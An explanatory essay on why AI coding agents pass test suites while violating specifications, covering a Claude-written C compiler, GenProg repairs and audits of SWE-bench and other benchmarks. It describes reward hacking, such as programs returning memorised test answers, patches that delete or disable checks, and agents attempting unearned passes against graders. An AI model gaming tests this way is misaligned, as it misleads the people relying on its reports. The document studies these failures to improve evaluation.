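# Why AI coding agents pass tests without satisfying specifications: capability, oversight or test design

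## What a test suite checks and what a specification asks

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. Programmers usually give it a task in ordinary language and some automated tests, which run the program and compare its results with the expected ones. Agents have become very good at passing these tests, but programs that pass every test often fail to do what the task description requires. Researchers disagree about whether the main cause is weak tests, the limits of the models, a lack of careful human review, or training that rewards models for passing tests.

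A specification states what a program must do. It may be a paragraph of English, a published standard such as the one for the C programming language, or a set of formulas in logic. A test suite is a finite set of checks, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with an expected one. It usually can't check every run the specification covers. SWEBOK, a guide to the body of knowledge in software engineering, includes this limit in its definition of testing, in which testers select a finite set of cases from a usually infinite domain of possible runs.

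### The agent's loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs commands. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model replies with a final message and control returns to the user.

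Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what Claude Code may do when a user types "fix the failing tests". It runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the suite again. If something still fails, it repeats the process.

Tests therefore give the agent its target and often determine when it stops. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of the same agent, Claude stops when the work looks done, and without a check it can run, a person has to notice every mistake. With a check, the agent keeps working until the check passes. Users can also install a script that blocks the agent from finishing while the check fails, though the software overrides the script after eight blocks in a row.

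The tests that an agent works to pass also tend to be used to judge its work. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observe that agents on long tasks produce more code than any developer can meaningfully review, so the test report becomes the main evidence that the program works. Benchmarks, the shared sets of tasks developers use to compare models, also mostly score agents by tests.

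### One function, three tests

For example, a specification might require a function to take a list of whole numbers and return a new list that contains each number once, in ascending order. If the input is not a list, the function must stop with an error. The test suite runs the function on three lists and checks that [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3], [2, 2, 1] gives [1, 2], and [5, 3, 5, 4] gives [3, 4, 5].

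Software engineers call whatever decides whether a result is right the oracle. Here it is a comparison with a stored answer, but it can also be a human reviewer, a second program known to be good, or a proof checker, which verifies a mathematical argument that the code meets its specification. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that recognises leap years. If it returns "false" for 1900, the tester can only judge that result by knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, the right answers take a lot of work to determine, which is known as the oracle problem. One way around it is to treat whatever the existing code does as correct, but then any bug already in the code will pass the tests. The paper reviewed studies of oracles that involve language models, and in just over half of them the oracle judged results without any specification.

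Now suppose an agent writes the sorting function in good faith. Its program checks that the input is a list, sorts it, and then removes duplicates by converting the result to a set, the Python data type for collections without repeats. Sets do not keep their members in order, but the standard version of Python happens to return a handful of numbers below 8 in ascending order, so all three tests pass. On the list 6, 8, 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6.

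*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar mistake in code that ChatGPT wrote. The exercise asked for the sorted, unique elements common to two lists. The last line of ChatGPT's code converted its sorted list to a set, which does not preserve order. The code passed the tests that came with the exercise but failed when the researchers added an input made of 6, 8 and 1.

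Another agent might write a program that doesn't sort at all. The program compares the input with the three lists in the test suite, returns the stored answer if it finds a match, and otherwise returns an empty list. This is reward hacking, which means behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The programs that Zhao and colleagues collected include a larger example, a 2,900-line "compiler" that consisted of a table of memorised test inputs.

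Both sorting programs are false passes, meaning programs that pass the tests but violate the specification.

### The picture in sets

Programmers sometimes draw the relationship between a specification, code and tests as overlapping circles. In the DZone article *Requirements, Code, and Tests*, one circle contains the behaviours the specification covers, another those the code implements, and a third those the tests check.

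Call the set of required behaviours S and the set of tested behaviours T. A program satisfies the specification if it does everything in S, and it passes if it does everything in T. A false pass does everything in T and misses something in S. Whatever it misses must lie in S but outside T, where no test looks. (Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, give a formal version of this picture.)

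For the sorting function, T has three members, while S has one for every possible list, including ten billion lists of ten single digits. Adding tests enlarges T, but no finite number of examples will cover S.

Tests can still provide evidence about inputs they don't include. Three correct results are evidence about a fourth if the program handles all lists by the same method and the testers chose their examples without regard to its weak spots. A program that stores the test answers breaks this inference completely, because somebody built it around those examples. An agent that edits its code until three particular tests pass can also weaken the inference, even if it never stores an answer, because it fixes the errors those tests expose and gets no signal about the rest.

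Researchers respond by splitting the tests into visible tests, which the agent can see or run while it works, and held-out tests, which cover the same task but are never shown to the agent and are used only for grading. Here is how the two faulty programs would do on four held-out lists.

| Held-out input | Required result | Program that sorts, then converts to a set | Program with stored answers |
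|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 | empty list |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | empty list |
| 7, 0, 7 | 0, 7 | 0, 7 | empty list |
| 9, 2 | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | empty list |

The held-out gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. The program that uses a set scores 100% on the visible tests and 50% on the held-out ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. The program that returns stored answers has a gap of 100 points.

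Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark around the difference between an agent's scores on visible and held-out tests, which they call the "reward hacking gap". In one task, the agent writes a database. The visible tests check each kind of query separately, such as joining two tables or grouping rows, while the held-out tests combine them in a single query. The specification already requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both suites, so impossible requirements cannot explain a large gap. A gap isn't always evidence of reward hacking, though, since an honest misunderstanding of Python's sets also produces one. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a program is correct either, because the held-out suite is also finite.

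Some agents are given no tests and write their own. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program stage by stage, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing its own tests was a very weak sign that an agent would pass the hidden ones. Most of the failures do not seem to come from unfair hidden tests. In a check of 60 stages, the first expectation to fail was stated in the current specification or an earlier one in 34 cases, and implied by those specifications in 12 more.

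### When a correct program fails

Suppose a colleague adds a fourth test to the sorting suite. It passes the function text instead of a list and requires an error with the exact message "Input must be a list". An agent submits a program that sorts every list properly, removes every duplicate, and stops with the error "Expected a list" when given text. The specification requires an error but doesn't fix its wording, so the program satisfies the specification but fails the suite. This is a false fail. The behaviour the program lacks, producing that exact message, is in T but not in S.

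Tests of this kind arise from the way researchers build benchmarks out of open-source projects. After someone reports a bug, a maintainer, one of the developers who decide which changes the project accepts, approves a fix and tests to go with it. The benchmark's builders then use the bug report as the specification, the tests as the grade, and the accepted human-written code as the reference solution, also called the gold patch. But the tests fit that one fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a case from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The specification was that a date field should no longer crash on very large numbers. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that appears nowhere in the bug report. A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

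The boundary of S can also be unclear. The specification doesn't define what the sorting function should do with a list that contains a word among its numbers, and two sensible programmers could choose differently. Liu and colleagues noticed that the descriptions in programming benchmarks often omit which inputs are valid or how to handle errors, so a capable model that interprets the task differently looks incapable.

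A stricter suite is therefore not necessarily better. Each new test may prevent some false passes, but it creates false fails if it requires a detail that the specification leaves open. Agents make both kinds of error when they write tests. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents turn 291 ordinary-language specifications into checks. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a program that met the specification on 15% to 27%.

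### Four explanations for one fault

Suppose a company ships the program that sorts and then converts to a set, and a customer receives 8, 1, 6. One can blame the tests for checking too little. A test with an 8 in its list would have exposed the error, and an agent that works until its tests pass would then have had to fix it. Adding a test helps much less when the program stores its answers, because the agent can add a fourth entry to its table.

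Limited ability is another possible explanation. A model that accounted for how Python's sets behave would have written a correct program from the same three tests. The results of Zhao and colleagues offer some support for this, since stronger models had smaller held-out gaps, although even the strongest still had a gap. The explanation looks weak for the stored answers, at least in so small a case, because a model that can write the table can surely sort a list. It is much less obvious that such a model could write a compiler or an operating system.

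Perhaps nobody looked closely enough. Any programmer who opened the file would spot a table of three answers within seconds. The misuse of a set is easier to overlook, and a closer look may not help much. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a machine-written statement of what must be true of its output. One of the functions was the exercise on sorted, unique common elements that ChatGPT had got wrong. The programmers judged correct statements accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49%, and they were about equally confident in both.

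The remaining explanation is training. Developers improve coding models by letting them attempt many tasks and reinforcing the attempts that score well. If the score depends on passing tests, a table of answers scores as well as a real sorting routine, and a model may learn to aim for a high score. On this view, reward hacking is a trained tendency that could persist even in models able to do the work.

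More than one of these explanations can hold for the same fault. A cause here is something without which the fault would not have occurred. The idea owes much to the philosopher David Lewis, who thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). By that standard, the customer's wrong answer has several causes, because a fourth list, a better model or an alert reviewer would each have prevented it.

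The standard is known to miss some real causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other, who would otherwise have fired, holds back. The shot caused the death, but the dictator would have died without it. The same can happen with a coding agent. A model might store the test answers in a table out of a trained habit, but also be unable to write the program correctly. Without the habit, it would make an honest but clumsy attempt that still failed the specification. If that attempt also passed the tests, an experimenter who counted only false passes might see no change and wrongly conclude that training had played no part in the original fault.

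## A C compiler that passed its test suite and accepted invalid programs

In February 2026, Anthropic released a compiler for the programming language C that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, and it must also catch programs that break the language's rules. This compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but it accepted many programs with elementary mistakes. In an appendix to *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues attribute this failure to the tests rather than to the model's ability or human oversight.

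*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini gave 16 agents a shared code repository and ran each in an endless loop, in which it picked a problem, worked on it, merged its changes and started again. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, databases and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including the torture suite of GCC, a long-established free compiler. Zhao and colleagues report that it passes all of the torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs that developers use to check compilers. They may have used a later version, since they count 186,000 lines.

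### Fifty failures

Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler on the tests from their own benchmark's C compiler task. It passed 97.8% of the 46 tests that agents normally see and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones, a difference of 14.5 percentage points. Nearly all the failures were on programs that GCC rejects. One declares the same variable twice in a function (`int x = 1; int x = 2;`), another gives three numbers to a function that takes two (`add(1, 2, 3)`), and a third puts text into a variable meant for a decimal number (`float x = "hello";`). The compiler should have reported an error for each of these programs, but it compiled all three without reporting any.

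The overall score overstates how well the compiler did on unfamiliar tests. A pass rate of 83.3% on 299 tests means 249 passes and 50 failures. Zhao and colleagues don't publish a score for each group, but their totals allow an estimate. The agents had already worked to pass 150 of the tests, which came from the torture suite. If the compiler passed all 150, it failed 50 of the other 149, a pass rate of 66%. It passed more than 97% of the 88 valid programs that combine several features of C, so it failed at most two of them. On the same assumption, it failed at least 48 of the remaining 61 tests, which covered error detection.

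| Group of held-out tests | Number | Estimated passes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs from the torture suite | 150 | 150 (assumed) |
| Valid programs that combine features | 88 | 86 to 88 |
| Invalid programs the compiler should reject | 61 | 11 to 13 |

With a 99% pass rate on the torture suite, one or two failures would move to the first row. If the 97% figure covers both groups of valid programs, up to 18 of the error-detection tests (30%) could be passes, but neither change would alter the pattern.

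The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on how many invalid programs the benchmark's builders included. The gap disappears without them, and would have been roughly 70 to 80 points if the held-out suite had contained only invalid programs. The agents that wrote the compiler also never saw the 46 "visible" tests, so this isn't really a held-out gap in the usual sense. It is hard to compare with the median gap of 55 points for autonomous agents on the same task, because those agents had been working to pass the 46 tests.

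### Whether the job included error checking

The missing errors violate the specification only if it required them. Carlini asked for an optimising compiler, written from scratch, that was "GCC-compatible" and able to compile the Linux kernel. GCC rejects the three programs above, so one could read "compatible" as requiring the same. But a programmer switching compilers mainly needs the new one to accept whatever the old one accepted. The agents seem to have read "compatible" that way. According to Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the code's documentation, the compiler silently ignores options it doesn't recognise so that it can be used in place of GCC.

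*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that the C standard contains 80 clauses of constraints and that a compiler must flag programs that violate them. A warning would be enough, so a test that demands a refusal goes slightly further than the standard. But the compiler gave no warning at all, so it still didn't meet the standard.

Zhao and colleagues say that their held-out tests add no requirements to the specification that comes with each task. But when they discuss this compiler, they appeal to the C language specification rather than the text of their own task. The agents that built the compiler never received that text. The fault is therefore a false pass if "a C compiler" means one that follows the standard. The brief didn't say so, but most people who write compilers would read it that way.

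### What the tests could have caught

The project's tests could hardly have exposed the problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, each one is a C program stored with its expected output and exit code. The test script compiles the program, runs it and compares the results. The format has no way to record that a program should fail to compile.

The agents' other checks had the same weakness. The agents tried to build open-source projects such as SQLite, whose code already compiles with other compilers. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel, Carlini used GCC as an oracle. His script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the bug was in the files that the new compiler had handled. GCC can detect thousands of invalid programs, but here it received only code from a working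 kernel, so the comparison didn't test whether the new compiler rejected invalid programs.

Under tests like these, adding an error check can only lower an agent's score. A check that is slightly too strict rejects a valid program and fails a test, but no test fails if the agent leaves the check out. This risk was probably real, because Carlini found that new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked before.

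Better tests would have found the fault quickly. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025) presents a generator of random C programs, and a later version of the paper includes a trial on this compiler. The researchers ran the generator for one minute, allowed some programs to break a few rules, and compared which programs the compiler and GCC accepted. The compiler accepted repeated declarations and global variables with non-constant initial values.

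Zhao and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that standard compiler suites omit error-detection tests. A public suite for people writing their own C compilers, listed by Ecosyste.ms, includes invalid programs and can require the compiler to exit with an error code on each. The Shape of Code mentions a free collection of tests for the standard's 80 constraint clauses. Somebody could have added either to the project.

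All this makes a strong case that the choice of tests was a cause, but not that it was the only one. The compiler also had trouble with valid programs, which its tests did cover. Regehr (2026), whose research group developed two generators of random test programs, cites an earlier trial in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from the other.

### Would a stronger model have done it unprompted?

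Most of the bugs Regehr later found were the kind people make when they write a compiler "without reading the standard closely and carefully". He asked Codex to fix them, giving it only short failing programs and good reference compilers. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 random programs from each generator and found no more mistranslations.

This suggests that a model of that period could repair the compiler once something pointed to the error. But Codex used a different model from the one that wrote the compiler, and the bugs were mistranslations of valid programs, not failures to reject invalid ones. Neither Carlini nor Zhao and colleagues report giving Opus 4.6 the error-detection tests to see whether it could pass them. More tests might not have been enough. When Zhao and colleagues gave other agents on the same task extra visible tests that combined features, the gap grew by 25 points.

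Another of the compiler's defects is better evidence about the agents' ability. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires a small piece of 16-bit code, which Linux limits to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes. Carlini tried hard to get past limitations like this one and couldn't, so the compiler hands that step to GCC. The agents fell short here even though they had a clear requirement and a clear failure to work on. They had neither for error detection, so their failure there is much weaker evidence about what they could do.

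An agent that can write a check when asked may also fail to realise that the check is needed. An experienced compiler writer wouldn't need a failing test to decide that `float x = "hello";` should produce an error. A stronger model might not need one either, in which case limited ability was also a cause, even though better tests would have compensated for it. Carlini's experience with earlier models gives this some support. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could. However, the agents could see whether a project compiled, so we can't infer from this improvement whether a stronger model would add checks without such feedback. Testing that would require giving a stronger model the same brief and tests, then counting the invalid programs its compiler rejects.

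### Two explanations from training

The Shape of Code offers a different reason for the missing checks. Language models learn from existing source code, nearly all of which compiles, so their training data contains few of the errors that a compiler must report. That may be part of the reason, but Lattner (2026) says in *The Claude C Compiler* that the training set clearly included the code of GCC and LLVM, another major compiler project. Those compilers check for errors, so the model had examples of how to do it.

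Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, also thought that several design choices suggested the agents' compiler was built to pass tests rather than to be general. He expected it to do badly beyond its test suite. Regehr's results, published two weeks later, count against the stronger claim that the compiler was so specialised for its tests that it couldn't be repaired. He had thought this quite possible, but 11 modest fixes were enough for the programs his generators produce. Even if Lattner is right about the design, the agents could have aimed at the tests without a habit from training, because they had been instructed to pass them.

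Human programmers have taken the same shortcut. aalmkainzi's bug report *chibicc accepts invalid code* lists repeated declarations and values of the wrong type among the errors accepted by chibicc, a small hand-written C compiler. Anyone who mainly wants valid programs to run can put off error checks, with or without training that rewards passing tests.

### How closely anyone was watching

Zhao and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 built the compiler "under continuous human supervision", and they take the case as evidence that even careful human guidance leaves a gap. But Carlini says he wanted to find out what agents could do "without active human intervention", and that he put most of his effort into the agents' tests and environment. The one human-written paragraph in Anthropic's documentation says that a person wrote tests for Claude to pass but never debugged interactively with it or gave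 feedback on code quality. It advises people not to use the compiler, since nobody had validated any of it for correctness.

The case can't show that close supervision would have failed, because nobody tried it. Carlini supervised more loosely, watching for the agents' mistakes and designing new tests in response. This makes it harder to attribute the failure to the test suite rather than to his oversight, since choosing the tests was most of what he did.

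An expert reviewer did notice the missing checks. The Shape of Code's author, who had written several industrial compilers and a book that goes through the C standard sentence by sentence, spent a few hours reading the code and ran examples from his book. He called the missing checks the compiler's "major blind spot". The agents' own notes on the parser include the line "No type checking during parsing", and he remarked that "no type checking" would have been more accurate.

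Few reviewers know C that well, and he was examining a finished compiler with a set of awkward examples ready. The people closest to the project may well have missed the problem. Carlini's post and Anthropic's documentation both list the compiler's known limitations, including details such as its handling of complex numbers, but neither mentions that it accepts invalid programs. Carlini does warn that people who watch an autonomous system pass its tests can too easily assume the work is finished, when it rarely is. A specialist would probably have found the gap in a few hours during those two weeks, although the agents would still have had to write the missing checks.

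## The case for test design: suites that check too little

Programs passed tests without meeting their specifications long before language models could write code. Around 2010, researchers built repair tools that edited a faulty program largely at random until it passed its test suite. The best known, GenProg, could only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program, and it kept the edits that passed the most tests. It had no understanding of the program and no behavior learned in training. If such a tool produces the same fault as a coding agent, the test suite is the obvious place to look for the cause in both cases.

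### Repairs that deleted the feature

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in open-source programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-ran its 414 published patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Only 110 passed the tests, and 104 of those were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. GenProg had found correct patches for only 2 of the 105 bugs.

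Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature got rid of the failure without causing any other test to fail. In libtiff, an image library, a safety check on large numbers was triggered when it shouldn't have been. The patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could do little except remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18. They concluded that a suite with limited coverage may be fine for human developers, who understand the application and want a correct fix, but not for an automatic search guided only by the tests.

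In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured the problem with held-out tests. They used 998 buggy programs written by students in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two test suites, one written by the instructor from the specification and one generated by a tool to exercise every branch of a reference program. GenProg and a similar tool patched the programs using the instructor's tests. The median patch passed all the tests used to build it and 75% of the held-out generated tests.

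The researchers also varied how many of the instructor's tests the tools could use, from a quarter to all of them. With more tests, the patches passed more of the held-out suite, though the relationship was loose. The tools and the bugs stayed the same, so the difference came from the tests.

One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program worked for five of the six possible orderings of three different numbers and returned nothing for the sixth. GenProg repaired it with the six generated tests:

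| Input | Required median |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 |

One of the resulting patches returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Among the six tests, only the input 2, 0, 1 meets that condition, and its third number happens to be the median, so the patched program passes them all. Given 6, 2, 8, it returns 8 instead of 6. It is wrong for two of the six orderings, so the repair made the program worse. The instructor's suite had only seven tests, but they included all six orderings and would have exposed the error.

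### What a run of passes can show

Passing tests can support a precise conclusion about a program if testers draw the inputs independently and at random from real use. If the program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in that use, it passes each test with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate *p* is 5% or more, the chance of 59 passes in a row is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 tests it would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest number that brings the chance below 5%. A tester who sees 59 passes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. This means that a program with a failure rate of 5% or more would pass all 59 tests less than one time in twenty, not that this program has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 5%.

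Stricter requirements take many more tests. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate one wants to rule out, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests. A specification usually requires even more, since it covers rare cases as well as common ones. If a program mishandles one input in a thousand, 59 random tests will miss the fault 94% of the time.

All of this depends on the tests being random. The faulty median program fails on a third of random orderings, so it would have about a 9% chance of passing six random tests and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing 59. It passed the six generated tests because the tool had picked them to exercise branches of another program, and half of them contain repeated numbers.

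The same limit applies to the C compiler. If its roughly 900 torture tests had been a random sample of valid C programs, passing them all would have bounded its failure rate at about 0.3%, but only on valid programs.

The derivation also assumes nobody used the tests to write or select the program. If 50 unrelated programs each fail on 5% of inputs, any one of them has only a 4.8% chance of passing all 59 tests, but there is about a 92% chance that at least one will. Someone who keeps trying programs until one passes therefore learns very little from the pass. GenProg worked roughly this way. A coding agent depends less on luck because it can read the error messages.

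Fresh random tests restore the bound as long as the agent can't use their results to revise its code. If it can, they become visible tests too.

### Earlier audits of SWE-bench

The tests in coding benchmarks are not a random sample of how software is used either. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark built from bug reports and accepted fixes, takes its tasks and tests from 12 Python projects. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 professional developers screen the tasks and released 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified. The developers mainly looked for vague descriptions and tests that would reject correct solutions, so a test suite that checked too little could still pass the screening.

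Two studies from 2025 looked for wrong solutions among those that had passed their tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark ran only the test files that the original developers had changed as part of their fix. When the researchers ran all of the projects' existing tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed.

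They then had a language model write tests to find differences between each patch and the reference solution, a method they call PatchDiff. PatchDiff found a difference in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimated that about 11% of all passes were wrong and that the agents' scores were about 6 percentage points too high.

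One of the wrong patches closely resembles GenProg's patches. In SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, a check for imaginary coordinates was rejecting ordinary points under a certain setting. The agent turned the check off whenever that setting was in use. The reference solution corrected the check, so it still rejects points with imaginary coordinates.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, added tests to the suites instead. A language model wrote the new tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case where an agent's patch and the reference solution behaved differently. They identified 36 tasks with inadequate tests across SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data, but the test removed values from both columns at once, so a patch that raised an error when only one column had a gap still passed. Together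 with errors in the grading software, the inadequate tests had let through 345 wrong patches. Correcting the results changed the ranks of 24% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

### TestJack's search for a failing test

UTBoost and PatchDiff each have a weakness that Yao and colleagues tried to remove in TestJack, published in October 2026. UTBoost's tests are set before anyone sees a new submission, so they catch only mistakes somebody anticipated. PatchDiff examines each submission but leaves a person to decide which differences matter.

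TestJack adds a third set, G, to the tested behaviours T and the required behaviours S from the sorting example. G contains everything the reference solution does. In a well-made task, T lies inside S and S lies inside G. The reference solution meets every requirement and also makes choices the specification leaves open, such as the wording of an error message.

Yao and colleagues search the part of S outside T, where every false pass goes wrong, for what they call a witness test. It has to meet three conditions:

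- it checks something that the task description requires
- the reference solution passes it
- the submission fails it

The first two conditions guard against different mistakes. A test based only on the description might contain a wrong expected answer, and running it on the reference solution will usually reveal that. A test based only on the reference solution might check for an arbitrary detail of that solution that the description doesn't require.

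The search uses two AI agents. The first sets up three copies of the project, one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with neither. It breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover. It then looks for suspicious code in the submission, especially code that the official tests never run, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The second agent reviews these tests against the task description alone and rejects any that require more than the description does. A submission loses its pass if it fails at least one of the tests that pass this review.

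Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing submissions from Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks. They overturned 1,545 of the passes, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passes audited | Passes overturned | Share overturned | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
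| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the overturned passes. Without it, the share falls to 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks.

Surprisingly, DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon did worst, even though their builders wrote new tests specifically to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. Task size may be part of the reason. DeepSWE asks for whole features, so each task has many requirements, and a submission that violates any one of them can lose its pass. If a submission has an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 25 untested requirements, it will violate at least one about 40% of the time. Many of the overturned submissions may therefore be mostly right.

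Some are wrong in ways that users would notice immediately. One SWE-bench Pro task asks for a change to Navidrome, a music server, so that it records where each album's image files are. The task description requires a new database column for this. The benchmark's only test for the task checks that the program collects the name of an image file while scanning a folder. A GPT-5.6 submission passed without creating the column, so it couldn't store what it collected. The benchmark's test ran only 6.7% of the lines the submission added. Navidrome's older tests fail on this submission with an error about the missing column, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

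Other faults are harder to foresee. One DeepSWE task requires a new way to store browser cookies, including "secure" cookies, which the program should send only over encrypted web connections. The official tests check that the program can import cookies and that it withholds secure cookies from unencrypted requests. One submission did both but dropped the "secure" mark from cookies it imported, so it would send them unencrypted. TestJack overturned 24 of the 42 passes on this task.

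### How far to trust the 34%

Running every new test on both programs removes one source of error, but language models still decide what the description requires. Stated requirements are fairly easy to judge. For unstated ones, Yao and colleagues check whether the tested models inferred them. If more than half of the models with passing submissions mostly skip an unstated requirement, the researchers attribute the problem to the description and don't count those submissions as failures. In one task, all 30 submissions gave an undefined setting the same meaning, which differed from the reference solution's. The rule seems fair there, but the researchers point out that it can also excuse submissions that neglect a clear requirement, if most models neglect it.

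The count can also miss false passes. If the reference solution lacks a required behaviour, it fails any test of that behaviour, and TestJack discards the test.

One version of TestJack audits only a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues tried it, it overturned 63.6% of passes, compared with 43% for the full audit, and the full audit agreed with only about half of its verdicts. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. The exact share of false passes therefore depends a lot on how strictly one reads a description. The Navidrome case and the 7.8% of passes that failed existing tests in the study by Wang and colleagues don't depend on that reading.

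### When the grader is at fault

A suite can contain the right tests and still give a false pass if the software that runs it misreports the results. This happened with many of GenProg's patches for PHP, a programming language. The script that tests PHP is itself written in PHP, and GenProg's grading software ran the script using the patched copy of PHP under test. A patch that broke PHP badly enough could make the script crash, which the software could count as a pass. Qi and colleagues found that only 29 of the 196 patches really passed. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not that the image it produced was correct.

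SWE-bench's software reads test results from a text log, and when a result ran over two lines, it could read a line of description as a test name. Yu and colleagues found errors in the lists of expected test results for 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After they corrected the software, 79 patches that had counted as passes turned out to be wrong.

A study from October 2026 shows how much one such error can matter, though it concerns customer-service agents, not coding agents. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examined τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers and update a company's database. The grading function runs the reference solution on the database to work out the correct final state, then leaves the database in that state. The function still returns the right verdict, so the benchmark's own software isn't affected. But Chen's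 software scored each conversation separately afterwards and read the reference solution's results instead of the agent's, so an agent could say goodbye without changing anything and still pass the database check.

Chen replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 conversations on a clean database, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had narrowly led, dropped to third.

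Simple checks can reveal faults like this. Chen's checks include confirming that the grader fails an agent that accomplishes nothing and passes the reference solution. A coding benchmark can likewise confirm that its tests fail on the unmodified program and pass on the accepted fix.

A more thorough remedy is to separate the grader from the code it evaluates. Most benchmarks must run an agent's program to grade it, and the program may be able to affect the tests or the report of their results. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, propose running the submitted program in one environment while a separate, trusted component holds the expected answers, sends the inputs, receives the outputs and decides the result. They converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two benchmarks to this design, and the new grader agreed with the original ones on 98.7% of ordinary attempts.

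They also had agents try to get unearned passes. The new grader rejected 75% of these attempts, and most of the others succeeded because the original tests were weak. Separation ensures that the verdict matches the program's outputs, but it doesn't add checks that the suite lacks.

### Whether "weak tests" explains anything

No finite test suite catches every error, so any false pass can be attributed to weak tests. This includes the program with stored answers, which most people would blame on whoever wrote it. Because weak tests explain every case equally well, citing them does little to explain any particular one.

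Some test suites are more incomplete than others, and the difference measurably affects results. Smith and colleagues got better repairs from the same tools by giving them more tests. The objection does hold against simply saying that a suite was incomplete.

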